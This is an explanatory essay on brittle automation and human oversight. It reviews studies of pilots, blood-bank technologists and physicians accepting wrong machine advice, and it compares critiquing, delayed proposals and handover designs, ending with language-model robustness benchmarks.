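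Part of the difference probably arose because pilots using the automatic version saw the eastern route from the start, while pilots sketching their own routes had to think of it themselves. Even someone choosing at random from the routes on the screen would therefore pick it more often with the automatic version. The same applies to the Portland flight, where a pilot sketching a route could take many paths around the storm and was unlikely to draw exactly the one the software would have proposed.

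The last flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, is consistent with this. It had a single storm near Dallas and only a few plausible routes, all easy to find. The northern route was shorter, but the storm was drifting northeast, and pilots normally prefer to pass upwind. The southern route used about 2 percent more fuel and took three minutes longer. Pilots disagreed about whether the extra margin was worth it, and Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right. Which version of the software the pilots used made no clear difference. Layton and colleagues also suggest that this may be because there were so few options.

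### Does it matter when the proposal arrives?

Smith et al. concluded in their 1997 article that a recommendation shown early in a person's evaluation can affect how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder summarize the study as finding that the software improved people's routes on average but sometimes made them worse when it was brittle, and that the harm seemed smaller if people explored the problem before seeing the computer's answer.

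The pilots' choices on the Texas flight give this only faint support. Search pilots saw a proposal when they asked for one, and automatic pilots saw it immediately, but three search pilots and four automatic pilots took the poor route. The timing may also have differed less between the groups than planned. One search pilot looked only briefly at the weather before he asked for a route. Others asked for the western route by allowing light turbulence and precipitation, so they may never have seen the poor proposal.

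Hayes and colleagues set out to look for the same effect in military planning, with software that lists the courses of action an enemy might take. They asked, among other things, whether a brittle proposal does less harm if planners first produce some solutions of their own. A clean test would show everyone the same poor proposal and vary only when it appears. The experiment with pilots could not do this, because its search version let each pilot decide when to ask for a route and what kind to ask for.

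## Why does the person in charge often miss the machine's mistake?

The usual safeguard against brittleness is a person who can override the machine. Pilots in the flight-planning study could reject any route the software proposed, but several accepted a poor one. AHRQ, a US government agency for health-care quality, points out that this safeguard depends on people reviewing the machine's output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Researchers had proposed most of the likely reasons by the mid-1980s, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how physicians respond to wrong advice.

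### Responsibility without authority

In his 1985 article, Woods pointed out that the user of an expert system stays responsible for the outcome even though the machine makes most of the decisions. She can overrule it in principle, but Woods doubted that she could in practice, because she can only accept or reject a finished answer. If the penalty for wrongly overriding the machine is high enough, she may never do it. Or she may reject everything and look for signs that the machine is unreliable. Woods called this a double bind and cited earlier reports of it among users of simpler decision aids and at an automated steel mill.

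Referring a case to a human specialist usually avoids the problem because the specialist takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it, whereas an expert system takes over only the decision.

The way people judge mistakes may worsen the bind. Woods and Cook describe research in which anesthesiologists rated identical care as substandard when they knew the patient had been harmed. That research did not involve machines, but a supervisor who expects such judgments has a reason to accept the machine's answer. If she accepts a wrong answer, she can at least point to the machine, but a mistaken override is hers alone.

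If the person in charge rejects the machine's answer, she is also left with a problem that the machine failed to solve. Woods quotes a 1984 description of software for laying out integrated circuits. When the program finished with five wires unconnected, the engineer had to fix the layout without knowing why the program had put everything else where it did, so he had to rethink the whole problem. He could at least see that the wires were missing, whereas a wrong diagnosis usually looks as complete as a right one.

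### How well can people filter a machine's answers?

Woods suggested analyzing the supervisor's job with signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The signal here is a wrong answer. How many wrong answers the supervisor catches depends partly on her *sensitivity*, her ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, and partly on her *threshold*, the amount of evidence she needs before she rejects an answer. Woods and Cook note that people do not always set thresholds consciously, and that a threshold may emerge from the habits of a group or organization.

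Suppose a machine is right in 95 percent of textbook cases, and its supervisor rejects 30 percent of its wrong answers and 2 percent of its right ones. Then 3.5 percent of all cases are wrong answers that she accepts (70 percent of 5), and 1.9 percent are right answers that she rejects (2 percent of 95). If she corrects every wrong answer she rejects, but replaces every right answer she rejects with a wrong one, the final answer is wrong in 5.4 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for the machine alone.

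Suppose the machine is right in only 20 percent of complicated cases and the supervisor's rejection rates stay the same. She then accepts a wrong answer in 56 percent of these cases (70 percent of the 80 percent that the machine gets wrong). She is still useful, because the pair gets about 44 percent of these cases right, while the machine alone would get 20 percent. But 74 percent of the answers she accepts are now wrong, compared with about 4 percent in textbook cases.

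The person in charge could catch more of the machine's mistakes by lowering her threshold for rejecting its answers. The standard version of signal detection theory assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. On that assumption, if her sensitivity stayed the same and she rejected 70 percent of wrong answers, she would also reject about 16 percent of right ones.

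| Kind of case | Threshold for rejecting | Wrong answers accepted (share of cases) | Right answers rejected (share of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | High | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Textbook | Low | 1.5% | 15% |
| Complicated | High | 56% | 0.4% |
| Complicated | Low | 24% | 3% |

The low threshold works poorly in textbook cases, unless wrong answers are very harmful, and very well in complicated ones. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold should equal the odds that the machine is right. Those odds are 19 to 1 in textbook cases, so the supervisor should reject an answer only when the evidence is more than 19 times as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one. In complicated cases the odds are 1 to 4, so the threshold is only one quarter. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, both thresholds fall by a factor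 of ten, but the textbook threshold is still 76 times the other. The supervisor therefore needs to know which kind of case she has, and a brittle machine usually gives her no warning.

The example also assumes she is equally sensitive in both kinds of case. She may do worse on the complicated ones, because the weak antibodies that would mislead a crude blood-bank program also confuse many technologists. She may instead do better, as a pilot who knows how Texas thunderstorms behave might.

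Woods wrote that very little was known about what makes people good at this filtering. He wondered whether they could catch a wrong answer because it looks odd for that type of problem, or because they know from experience that the machine usually gets that situation wrong. Such experience builds up slowly if failures are rare. If a user sees 200 cases a year and one in 20 is complicated, the machine in the example gives her wrong answers on about eight of the ten complicated cases, and she notices two or three of them.

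### Fixation

People can also see the evidence against an answer and explain it away. Woods and Cook define fixation as failing to revise an assessment or course of action despite opportunities to do so. The original assessment is usually reasonable, given how little people know at that stage. When new evidence points to a different one, they overlook the evidence or reinterpret it to fit. The operators at Three Mile Island seem to have done this.

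Garden-path problems are especially likely to cause fixation. In these problems, strong early clues point to a plausible wrong answer, and the clues to the right answer come later and are usually weaker. The case of the blood-bank patient whose weak anti-Jka looked like anti-K comes close to this. According to Woods and Cook, people who get such problems wrong are applying a usually reliable method to a problem it does not suit, and they do not necessarily lack knowledge.

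Fixation has a more reasonable cause than stubbornness. Many changes in a plant or a patient mean nothing, and someone who reconsiders everything at each new reading may never form a coherent picture.

A machine's answer can serve as the strong early clue. Woods asked in 1985 whether a machine that offered its own solution would broaden or narrow the user's search for alternatives. In the flight-planning study, pilots who saw an immediate proposal explored fewer alternatives on one flight and more on another.

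Woods and Cook report that it usually takes someone with a fresh point of view to break a fixation. A supervisor who has followed the machine's prompts from the start may be poorly placed to offer that view, because all she knows about the case may be what those prompts led her to find out.

The person in charge sometimes learns of a mistake only from its consequences. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that airline crews usually discovered they had misunderstood the automation not from their displays but when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have leveled off. That could leave them too little time to recover. A technologist who accepts the wrong antibody may get no sign of the error until a patient reacts to the transfusion.

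### Skills that fade without practice

Recognizing a bad answer takes skill, and automation may take away the practice that maintains it. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* about industrial plants where operators take over only when the automation cannot cope. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. A formerly expert operator may therefore take over with a beginner's skill when something is probably wrong with the plant and the job requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

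Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. An operator who suddenly has to take over from the automation gets no such preparation. She can't make up for it by watching more closely, because even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes try to enforce attention by having operators log the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

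When designers install a computer because human judgment is not good enough for a task, the operator has to use that same judgment to decide whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

One remedy is for the supervisor to solve each problem herself and compare answers. This keeps her in practice, but it can cancel the machine's benefit. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Woods objected that the comparison has the person and the machine duplicate each other's work when they could be contributing different things. Two similar methods can also share a flaw, so a technologist who forgets about dosage would find that the crude blood-bank program's answer matched hers.

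The evidence on skill loss from modern AI is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After clinics began to use AI routinely, the share of examinations done without AI that found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study compared two periods without randomization, so another change between them may explain the drop.

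In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before and 27.2 percent after, a difference well within chance. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. But some of them did only a few examinations in the last phase, and once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, there was no clear change from the starting rate. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a drop to roughly 23 percent. Most of the doctors had also done only about 100 examinations with the AI,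 so a loss that takes years to develop would not have shown up. Neither study tested whether doctors had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

### Complications bring more work

Woods and Patterson's escalation principle is that the more trouble there is in whatever people are managing, the more they have to monitor, work out and communicate. If a computer is awkward to use or its answers need checking, the extra work also tends to fall in the busiest period.

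The space shuttle's hydraulic leak shows how the work grows. The controllers responsible for the mechanical systems needed one quick calculation to decide not to abort. Next they had to tell the flight director and the rest of the team about the leak and plan what to do before the shuttle reached orbit. Their goals conflicted, because they wanted to protect the power units but also to learn more about the leak. They then had to pass the plan on to the astronauts and answer questions from the controllers of other affected systems and the engineers who had designed the units. Meetings about the rest of the mission followed, more specialists joined, and some questions that had seemed settled came up again.

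The controllers coped well, partly because they worked over shared audio channels, so colleagues could overhear the news without anyone repeating it. The meetings also gave people a chance to find errors in one another's assessments.

No machine gave wrong advice in this case, so it illustrates only the growth in work. That growth matters to anyone who supervises a brittle machine, because when complications pile up, the machine's answer is more likely to be wrong and the supervisor has less time to check it than in a textbook case. Woods and Patterson based the principle on observations of many real and simulated incidents, but they do not estimate how many mistakes people miss because of it.

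They use the principle to explain what the aviation researcher Earl Wiener called clumsy automation, which reduces people's work in quiet periods and adds to it in busy ones. In the early 1980s, the nuclear industry tried to automate fault diagnosis but gave up. The systems could not work without human help, and they added to the flood of data that operators faced after a fault.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

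*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

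Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The flawed group's advice contained errors in only half of its cases. If the errors affected scores only in those cases, the gap in them was about twice as large.

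The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from wrong advice harming one group and how much from right advice helping the other. It also cannot show whether the training helped, because everyone had it, but 20 hours of training did not prevent a large gap.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering each one, they saw an answer from CORA, a program that searches medical texts and cites its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

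On 48 occasions, a physician had the right answer and CORA then gave a wrong one. The physician held firm on 31 of them. The outcome depended heavily on whether the physician thought that a source supported CORA:

| What the physician did | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
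| Did not adopt CORA's answer when CORA was right and the physician was wrong | 28 of 121 (23%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

In signal detection terms, the physicians had some sensitivity to wrong advice, since they resisted it more often than right advice in both columns. But the difference between the columns is larger, which suggests that a source that seemed to support an answer mainly raised their threshold for rejecting it. This was partly sensible, because on questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 93 percent of the time when a majority saw support for its answer and 66 percent of the time when they did not.

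The most alarming result rests on small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive sources. Physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have been more likely to see its sources as supportive. Wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been answers to harder questions.

Other attempts to explain a machine's advice have provided limited protection against its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

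Experience seems to help more, but it is far from full protection. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on reading mammograms. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers were right 19.8 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8 percent and the most experienced 45.5 percent. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

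### When is it reasonable to rely on the machine?

People who accept a machine's answers without much checking may have noticed that it is usually right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. Pathologists adopted a wrong answer to harmful effect in 12, by the trial's strict definition. Being more suspicious of a machine that accurate could easily do more harm than good.

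People can also rely on a machine too little. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 92 percent. According to an essay in the medical journal JAMA, summarized by Medical Economics, where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together, so a supervising physician could make care worse.

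The invented supervisor fits that argument in textbook cases, where she slightly increases the number of mistakes. But a machine's good overall record may come mostly from textbook cases. If one case in 20 is complicated, her machine is right about 91 percent of the time overall, and she has good reason to trust it. Yet nearly half of the wrong answers she accepts come from the complicated cases. Removing her would let more mistakes through in those cases, because she catches 30 percent of the machine's mistakes there. Whether she is worth keeping depends on how common complicated cases are and how much harm a mistake in one of them does.

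A supervisor can also accept a wrong answer without over-relying on the machine, if none of the evidence she had showed that it was wrong. It is harder to tell whether the dermatology physicians over-relied on it. Fifteen times, one of them gave up a right answer for a wrong one that a cited source seemed to support. The physician had whatever evidence had led to the right answer, but the source appeared to contradict it.

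## Which ways of dividing the work reduce the harm?

Training and experience only partly protect people from a machine's wrong answers, so researchers have also tried changing what the machine does and when. Some of the most direct tests have been of critiquing, in which the software only comments on the person's own work.

### Critiquing compared with no help

In 1995, Guerlain and colleagues reported a test of AIDA, the Antibody Identification Assistant, a critiquing program for the blood-bank task. One group of medical technologists solved four cases with AIDA's comments, and another group solved them without decision support. The group with AIDA had a lower rate of misdiagnosis. If the program made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200,000 experiments, though this figure doesn't show how many misdiagnoses the program prevented.

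AIDA's knowledge did not fully cover one of the four cases. On that case, Guerlain and colleagues claim only "a trend" toward better performance, which usually means a difference that chance could explain. Each person gave only one answer on the case, so even a large benefit might be hard to distinguish from chance. If, for example, eight of 16 people got the case wrong without the program and three of 16 got it wrong with the program, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large about 14 percent of the time. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that critiquing helps across a mix of cases, but only weak evidence that it helps on a case the program's knowledge does not fully cover.

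In the 1996 pilot, Guerlain and colleagues found 29 percent more errors with software that completed steps than with software that critiqued. Irandoust (2006) evidently describes the same comparison in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a review for Canada's defense research agency. According to Irandoust, the two designs did not differ statistically on cases the computer handled competently, and the 29 percent increase was in misdiagnoses of a case where its knowledge was brittle. If so, the errors rose where brittleness would be expected to cause them. But the figure then depends on one answer from each of the 32 technologists, so chance is harder to rule out.

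Comments from software can also help people who are still learning the task. *The Transfusion Medicine Tutor* describes a study of 30 students who learned to identify antibodies with a teaching program. Students who had the program's tutoring functions switched on, and an instructor available, went from no correct answers on a first case to between 80 and 93 percent correct on later ones. Students with those functions switched off went from 7 to 27 percent. The instructor may have contributed to the gain. Tutoring has a different purpose from critiquing, which mainly reminds people of skills they already have.

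### How a critic finds a mistake

A critiquing program, or critic, comments on the user's solution. Irandoust distinguishes two kinds. A *comparative* critic works out its own solution and reports how the user's differs. An *analytical* critic checks the user's work against a list of requirements and known errors, without solving the problem itself. HYDRA, an analytical critic for kitchen design, had only 24 rules but helped both amateurs and experts.

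A comparative critic needs nearly as much knowledge as an expert system and can be brittle in the same way. An analytical critic can be useful with much less knowledge, just as a spelling checker can find a misspelled word without being able to write the sentence.

AIDA made five kinds of check. The table applies them to the invented patient from the blood-bank example, whose weak anti-Jka looked like anti-K. The technologist has wrongly ruled out anti-Jka because cell 2, which has only a single dose of the Jka antigen, did not react. The particular rules in the last column are hypothetical.

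| Check | What it looks for | Result for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of commission | A step the technologist should not have taken | Flags the ruling out of anti-Jka, if the rule allows for dosage |
| Errors of omission | A step she should have taken | Finds nothing, because she ruled out every antibody she could |
| Incomplete protocol | Too little independent evidence | Flags anti-Jka, if the protocol requires two nonreacting cells to rule out an antibody |
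| Consistency with the data | Reactions that the answer does not explain | Finds nothing, because anti-K explains both reactions |
| Plausibility | An answer that is very rare in such a patient | Finds nothing, because anti-K is an ordinary antibody |

The protocol check would catch the mistake even if the designers had forgotten about dosage, because cell 2 is the only evidence against anti-Jka. It would also flag anti-Fya, which the technologist correctly ruled out using cell 3 alone, so the extra protection leads to some unnecessary testing. A critic with overlapping checks can sometimes catch the effects of a complication that no single rule describes, which is harder for a program that follows one chain of rules to a conclusion.

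### When a critic is silent or misleading

A critiquing system does not flag mistakes that its checks do not cover. A spelling checker, for example, accepts "form" when the writer meant "from". Someone who has come to expect a comment after every mistake may take the lack of one as approval, and that inference is least safe in complicated cases.

Wrong comments cause a different problem. Irandoust warns that a comparative critic may object to a good solution because it differs from the program's own, and that users may respond by making their work more like the program's. On the Texas flight, a comparative critic built from the flight-planning software would have compared a pilot's sensible western route with its own poor eastern one and pointed out that the western route had more forecast turbulence, which is why several pilots rejected that route. The critic's only advantage over software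 that proposes a route immediately would be that the pilot had already worked out a route and perhaps thought about the forecast.

Missing facts can also make comments wrong. Irandoust describes a simulation by Kuilboer and colleagues in which human reviewers played the part of a critic for general practitioners. Over 87 patient visits, the reviewers made 90 requests for further information, and the doctors answered 64 percent of them. The reviewers then changed 26 percent of their comments and added 15 new ones. Kuilboer and colleagues concluded that limited data did not prevent useful comments. That seems fair for the average visit, but a quarter of the comments changed when only some of the missing information arrived. The reviewers were also human and could recognize that something was missing. Irandoust notes that software may not cope with gaps as easily.

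A critic's developers also have to decide when it should comment. A passive critic waits for the user to ask. Irandoust cites a study in which designers often asked so late that fixing the problem had become too expensive. An active critic comments without being asked, which can interrupt people at a bad moment. The developers of Framer, a critic for window layouts on a computer screen, suggested that a critic step in when a choice looks doubtful and later choices are likely to depend on it. Ruling out an antibody fits this description well.

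It is unclear how far AIDA's success would carry over to other work. Irandoust reports doubts about critics in medical diagnosis, where partial knowledge may not be enough to produce useful comments. Identifying antibodies is a kind of diagnosis, but it has a settled procedure, a limited list of answers and well-known errors. The developer of ATTENDING, an early critic for anesthesia, concluded that the method needed a narrow subject and moved on to high blood pressure. Critiquing also requires a person with the ability and time to do the task, so it cannot replace the software that locks an aircraft's thrust reversers.

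### Seeing what the machine is doing and redirecting it

Designers have less direct evidence about work that a machine has to do itself. *Making Brittle Technologies Useful* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2017) announced an expert panel that would ask what guidance existed for designing joint systems that still work well when a problem exceeds the machine's competence. The panelists included Philip Smith and Emilie Roth, who had worked on the core experiments decades earlier.

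Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that automation needs two properties from the beginning of its design. *Observability* lets users see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, in relation to the state of the process. *Directability* lets users easily redirect the machine when they recognize a need to intervene. They also argue that many joint systems perform adequately only because people are resourceful enough to make up for machines that lack these properties.

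The accidents at Amsterdam and Warsaw illustrate the argument. At Amsterdam, the autothrottle was hard to observe because two of its behaviors looked the same in the cockpit. The Warsaw crew could not redirect the software that locked their thrust reversers. Neither accident shows how much a better design would have helped. Letting a crew override the lock can also be dangerous, because they could do so by mistake in the air.

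The flight-planning experiment suggests that directability is of limited use without observability. Pilots with the search version could redirect the software by changing its limits, but they could not see from a proposed route that the search had treated the forecast as certain. They chose the poor Texas route almost as often as the pilots who received it automatically.

A more observable version might have displayed, next to each route, the assumption that the storms would be exactly where forecast. This would follow Davis's advice to state a model's assumptions openly. It could also have shown how close the route came to the nearest severe cell. An experiment would be needed to find out whether pilots would have acted on the information, since people can ignore a warning that appears beside every route.

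### Offering several alternatives

A program that shows several solutions lets the user compare them, and might keep her from treating the first one as the default. This may not be enough, because in the Texas flight nearly all the pilots with automatic proposals had worked out an alternative in detail, and several still chose the poor route.

Alternatives from the same model can also share a flaw. If a search treats the forecast as certain, its three best routes may all pass through gaps between storms, and those gaps could close. The software could offer a more useful set by moving the storms 30 miles in each direction, searching again, and showing which routes remained clear in every version. The planner could then compare how well the routes withstand a wrong forecast, which is what the pilots needed to know in Texas. This would still cover only the assumptions that the designers thought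 to vary.

Critics can also offer alternatives. Irandoust mentions a program for planning the San Francisco water department's operations. It commented on the user's plan and also proposed its own. Its developers thought this was useful where several approaches are valid and the choice is partly subjective. Their opinion does not show that users made better plans.

### Delaying the machine's proposal

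If the user has to answer before seeing the machine's proposal, she has a basis for judging it. She also gets a sign that the case may be complicated, which a brittle machine usually does not provide.

Suppose a person working alone is right in 90 percent of textbook cases and 70 percent of complicated ones, while a machine is right in 99 percent and 40 percent. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated, and that they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.

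| | Textbook cases | Complicated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Person and machine disagree | 11% | 54% |
| Machine is right when they disagree | 92% | 22% |
| Person is right when they disagree | 8% | 78% |

The person and the machine disagree five times as often in complicated cases as in textbook ones. A disagreement should prompt the person to look for a complication, because a fixed rule about whose answer to prefer would do badly in one kind of case or the other. If she saw the machine's answer first and adopted it, there would be no disagreement to notice. Comparing answers also helps less if the person and the machine tend to make the same mistakes.

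The evidence from real users is weaker than the arithmetic. The flight-planning experiment only weakly supported the idea that a later proposal does less harm. In the dermatology experiment with CORA, every physician answered before seeing CORA's answer, but they still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA contradicted them. Answering first therefore does not prevent harm from bad advice. We cannot tell from this experiment whether it reduces the harm, because no group saw CORA's answer first.

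When the physicians changed their answers, they corrected far more mistakes than they introduced, so a rule that made people reluctant to change their first answer could prevent more corrections than new mistakes. A test that varied when people see the advice should therefore include both right and wrong advice, count both corrections and new mistakes, and record the extra time that answering first takes.

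### When fuller automation does better

When a program only critiques a person's work, the person still has to do all of it, and some errors remain. A technologist who marks hundreds of charts will occasionally read the wrong row or skip a cell, and the critiquing program will catch only some of those slips. A program that does the marking itself does not make errors from fatigue. If nearly all cases are textbook cases, its consistency may matter more than the person's ability to handle the exceptions.

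Whether supervised full automation or critiquing leads to fewer wrong answers depends on the mix of cases. In a made-up example, when a person supervises full automation, the final answer is wrong in 1 percent of textbook cases and 60 percent of complicated ones. With critiquing, it is wrong in 4 percent of textbook cases and 30 percent of complicated ones.

| Complicated cases as a share of all cases | Wrong answers with automation | Wrong answers with critiquing |
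|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| 9.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 15% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| 30% | 18.7% | 11.8% |

The error rate with automation is 3 percentage points lower than with critiquing in textbook cases, but 30 points higher in complicated ones. The two designs therefore lead to the same number of mistakes when there are ten textbook cases for every complicated one, so that about 9 percent of cases are complicated. Above that share, critiquing leads to fewer mistakes.

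The break-even point falls if mistakes in complicated cases do more harm than other mistakes. If they do three times as much harm, critiquing does less harm overall once about 3 percent of cases are complicated. If they do ten times as much, the break-even point is about 1 percent. A hospital might reasonably use weights like these if its complicated cases tend to involve patients who have had many transfusions and will need more.

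The extra time critiquing may take counts against it. If 15 percent of cases are complicated, critiquing prevents about 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases. If it also takes ten minutes longer per case, the laboratory spends about 167 extra hours, or roughly eight and a half hours per mistake prevented. That time is well spent if the mistake could kill a patient, but hard to justify if someone would catch it the next day. Extra work on routine cases may also leave staff with less time for the complicated ones, an effect the table does not include.

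To use this calculation, a laboratory needs separate error rates for textbook and complicated cases, and existing studies provide little help. Irandoust's account of the blood-bank comparison suggests that critiquing may be no less accurate than automation on cases the program handles well. If it is equally accurate on those cases and better on complicated ones, it makes fewer mistakes whatever the mix. But a small experiment cannot establish equal accuracy on textbook cases, because researchers would need more than 400 independent cases for each design to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 1 and 4 percent. The software in the pilot also automated parts of the analysis on request, so the result does not directly apply to a program that does everything.

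### Handing over when the conditions fail

If the machine could detect complications, designers could combine the two arrangements. The machine would process textbook cases itself and switch to critiquing for complicated ones. In the invented comparison, if 5 percent of cases were complicated and the machine sorted them perfectly, about 2.5 percent of answers would be wrong, fewer than with either design alone.

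Detecting a complication is often easier than responding to it correctly. A sensor can detect standing water without knowing how to stop an aircraft on it. Detection also avoids much of the problem of combinations. In the earlier example with 20 independent complications, a program needs only 20 checks to detect whether any is present. If it handed over every case with a complication, it would hand over about 33 percent of cases. If it also had a correct response for each complication on its own, it would need to hand over only the cases with two or more, or about 6 percent.

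False alarms limit the benefit. If each of the 20 checks wrongly reports a complication in 1 percent of cases, about 18 percent of textbook cases will trigger at least one false alarm. Suppose the machine in the invented comparison sends these cases to critiquing and detects only half of the complicated ones. If 5 percent of cases are complicated, 3.7 percent of answers are wrong, compared with 4.0 percent under full automation. Most of the gain from perfect sorting is lost, and staff have more work.

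A machine can also check for evidence that contradicts its conclusion, even if nobody has listed the complication that caused the conflict. At Warsaw, checking the nose gear and the recorded height could have revealed the conflict without any knowledge of crosswinds or aquaplaning. The designers would still have had to decide what the system should do next. The crew had only seconds, so letting them deploy the reversers would have been much more useful than displaying a message to assess the situation.

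When there is more time, it matters how the machine hands over the case. If it just stops, the person has to take on a difficult case without knowing what has happened so far, which is the problem Bainbridge described in automated plants. A blood-bank program could instead leave its chart open, return the antibodies it had ruled out on doubtful evidence to the list of possibilities, and report that the reactions were too weak for its usual method. The technologist would then know where to begin, though she would also need regular practice on ordinary cases to keep up her skills.

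Some human organizations already change who does what when a situation becomes unusual. *Integrated System Design* (Naikar and Elix, 2016) describes field research on a large fire department where the first captain to arrive takes command and assigns roles as more people come. Formal ranks stay the same, but decisions can move quickly to whoever has the most relevant expertise. If the current approach isn't working, the team withdraws and regroups. Surgical teams make similar changes. A senior physician may take over a step when a complication requires more skill, or an anesthetist may help a short-handed nurse.

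Naikar and Elix argue that designers should work out in advance all the ways people could divide the work, without tying each one to a particular situation. Interfaces, training and automation should then support all of them, so that workers can reorganize even in events nobody foresaw. A blood bank designed this way would let a technologist take back one step, ask a colleague to do it, or return the whole case to the software, without restarting the analysis. The proposal draws on observations of how people adapt, and Naikar and Elix acknowledge that researchers still have to validate it and test whether it is feasible in industry.

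## Do systems that learn from data fail in the same way?

Most of the systems described so far follow rules or limits that people wrote down. Language models and driverless cars learn much of their behavior from examples instead. They can still be brittle, because a pattern that holds in nearly all the examples may not hold in a complicated case. But they can handle complications that nobody planned for, which expert systems rarely could.

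### Patterns that nobody wrote

In a typical training run, a program feeds an example to the model, compares its output with the desired output, and slightly adjusts the many numbers that determine the output. After enough repetitions, the model reproduces whatever patterns reduced its errors on the examples. Developers choose the examples and the training method, but nobody writes the resulting rule.

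Suppose a blood bank trains a model on past patients' records to rule out antibodies. If every antibody in the records was strong, the crude rule that ignores dosage would never have ruled out an antibody that a patient had, so the model could fit the records without learning the double-dose precaution. Even if 1 percent of the patients had weak antibodies, the crude rule would be right for at least 99 percent of patients. The model may therefore learn a similar rule and miss the weak anti-Jka, as the hypothetical hand-written program did. In the hand-written program, though, someone could find the mistake by reading the rules.

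Davis complained that rule-based programs have no notion of "almost". Learned models do have one, in the sense that similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs. This helps when a case differs from the textbook in ways that don't matter, but hurts when the only difference is a fact that changes the answer.

Learned models can also draw on much more information. An expert system ignores any fact that its rules don't mention, but every word of a question can affect a language model's answer. If the question about Davis's student with a sore throat, fever and fatigue also mentioned a recent trip to a region with malaria, a language model could use that fact without anyone writing a rule about travel, because its training text covers malaria and where people catch it. Researchers have to test whether the trip would affect the answer enough.

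Individual errors are harder to fix without side effects in systems that learn from data. XCON's programmers could add an exception without changing the general rule, though the exceptions accumulated. Retraining a model on new examples may change its answers to unrelated questions, so developers have to test those again too.

### Old answers to altered problems

Researchers usually test language models for this kind of failure by altering problems that the models can already solve. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned school arithmetic problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed automatically. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that changing a value or inserting a clause could reduce accuracy by more than 60 percent.

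Changing the names and numbers in a problem doesn't add a complication, because the standard method still works. A model that fails after such a change is relying on details that should not matter. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated this weakness from one that matters more for brittleness, which is failing to adapt when the standard method stops working. They took 279 of the hardest problems from a well-known set of competition mathematics problems and had 12 doctoral students write two variants of each. The original method could still solve one variant, while the other looked almost the same but could no longer be solved that way.

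| Model | Original problems | Original method still works | Original method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 32% | 10% |

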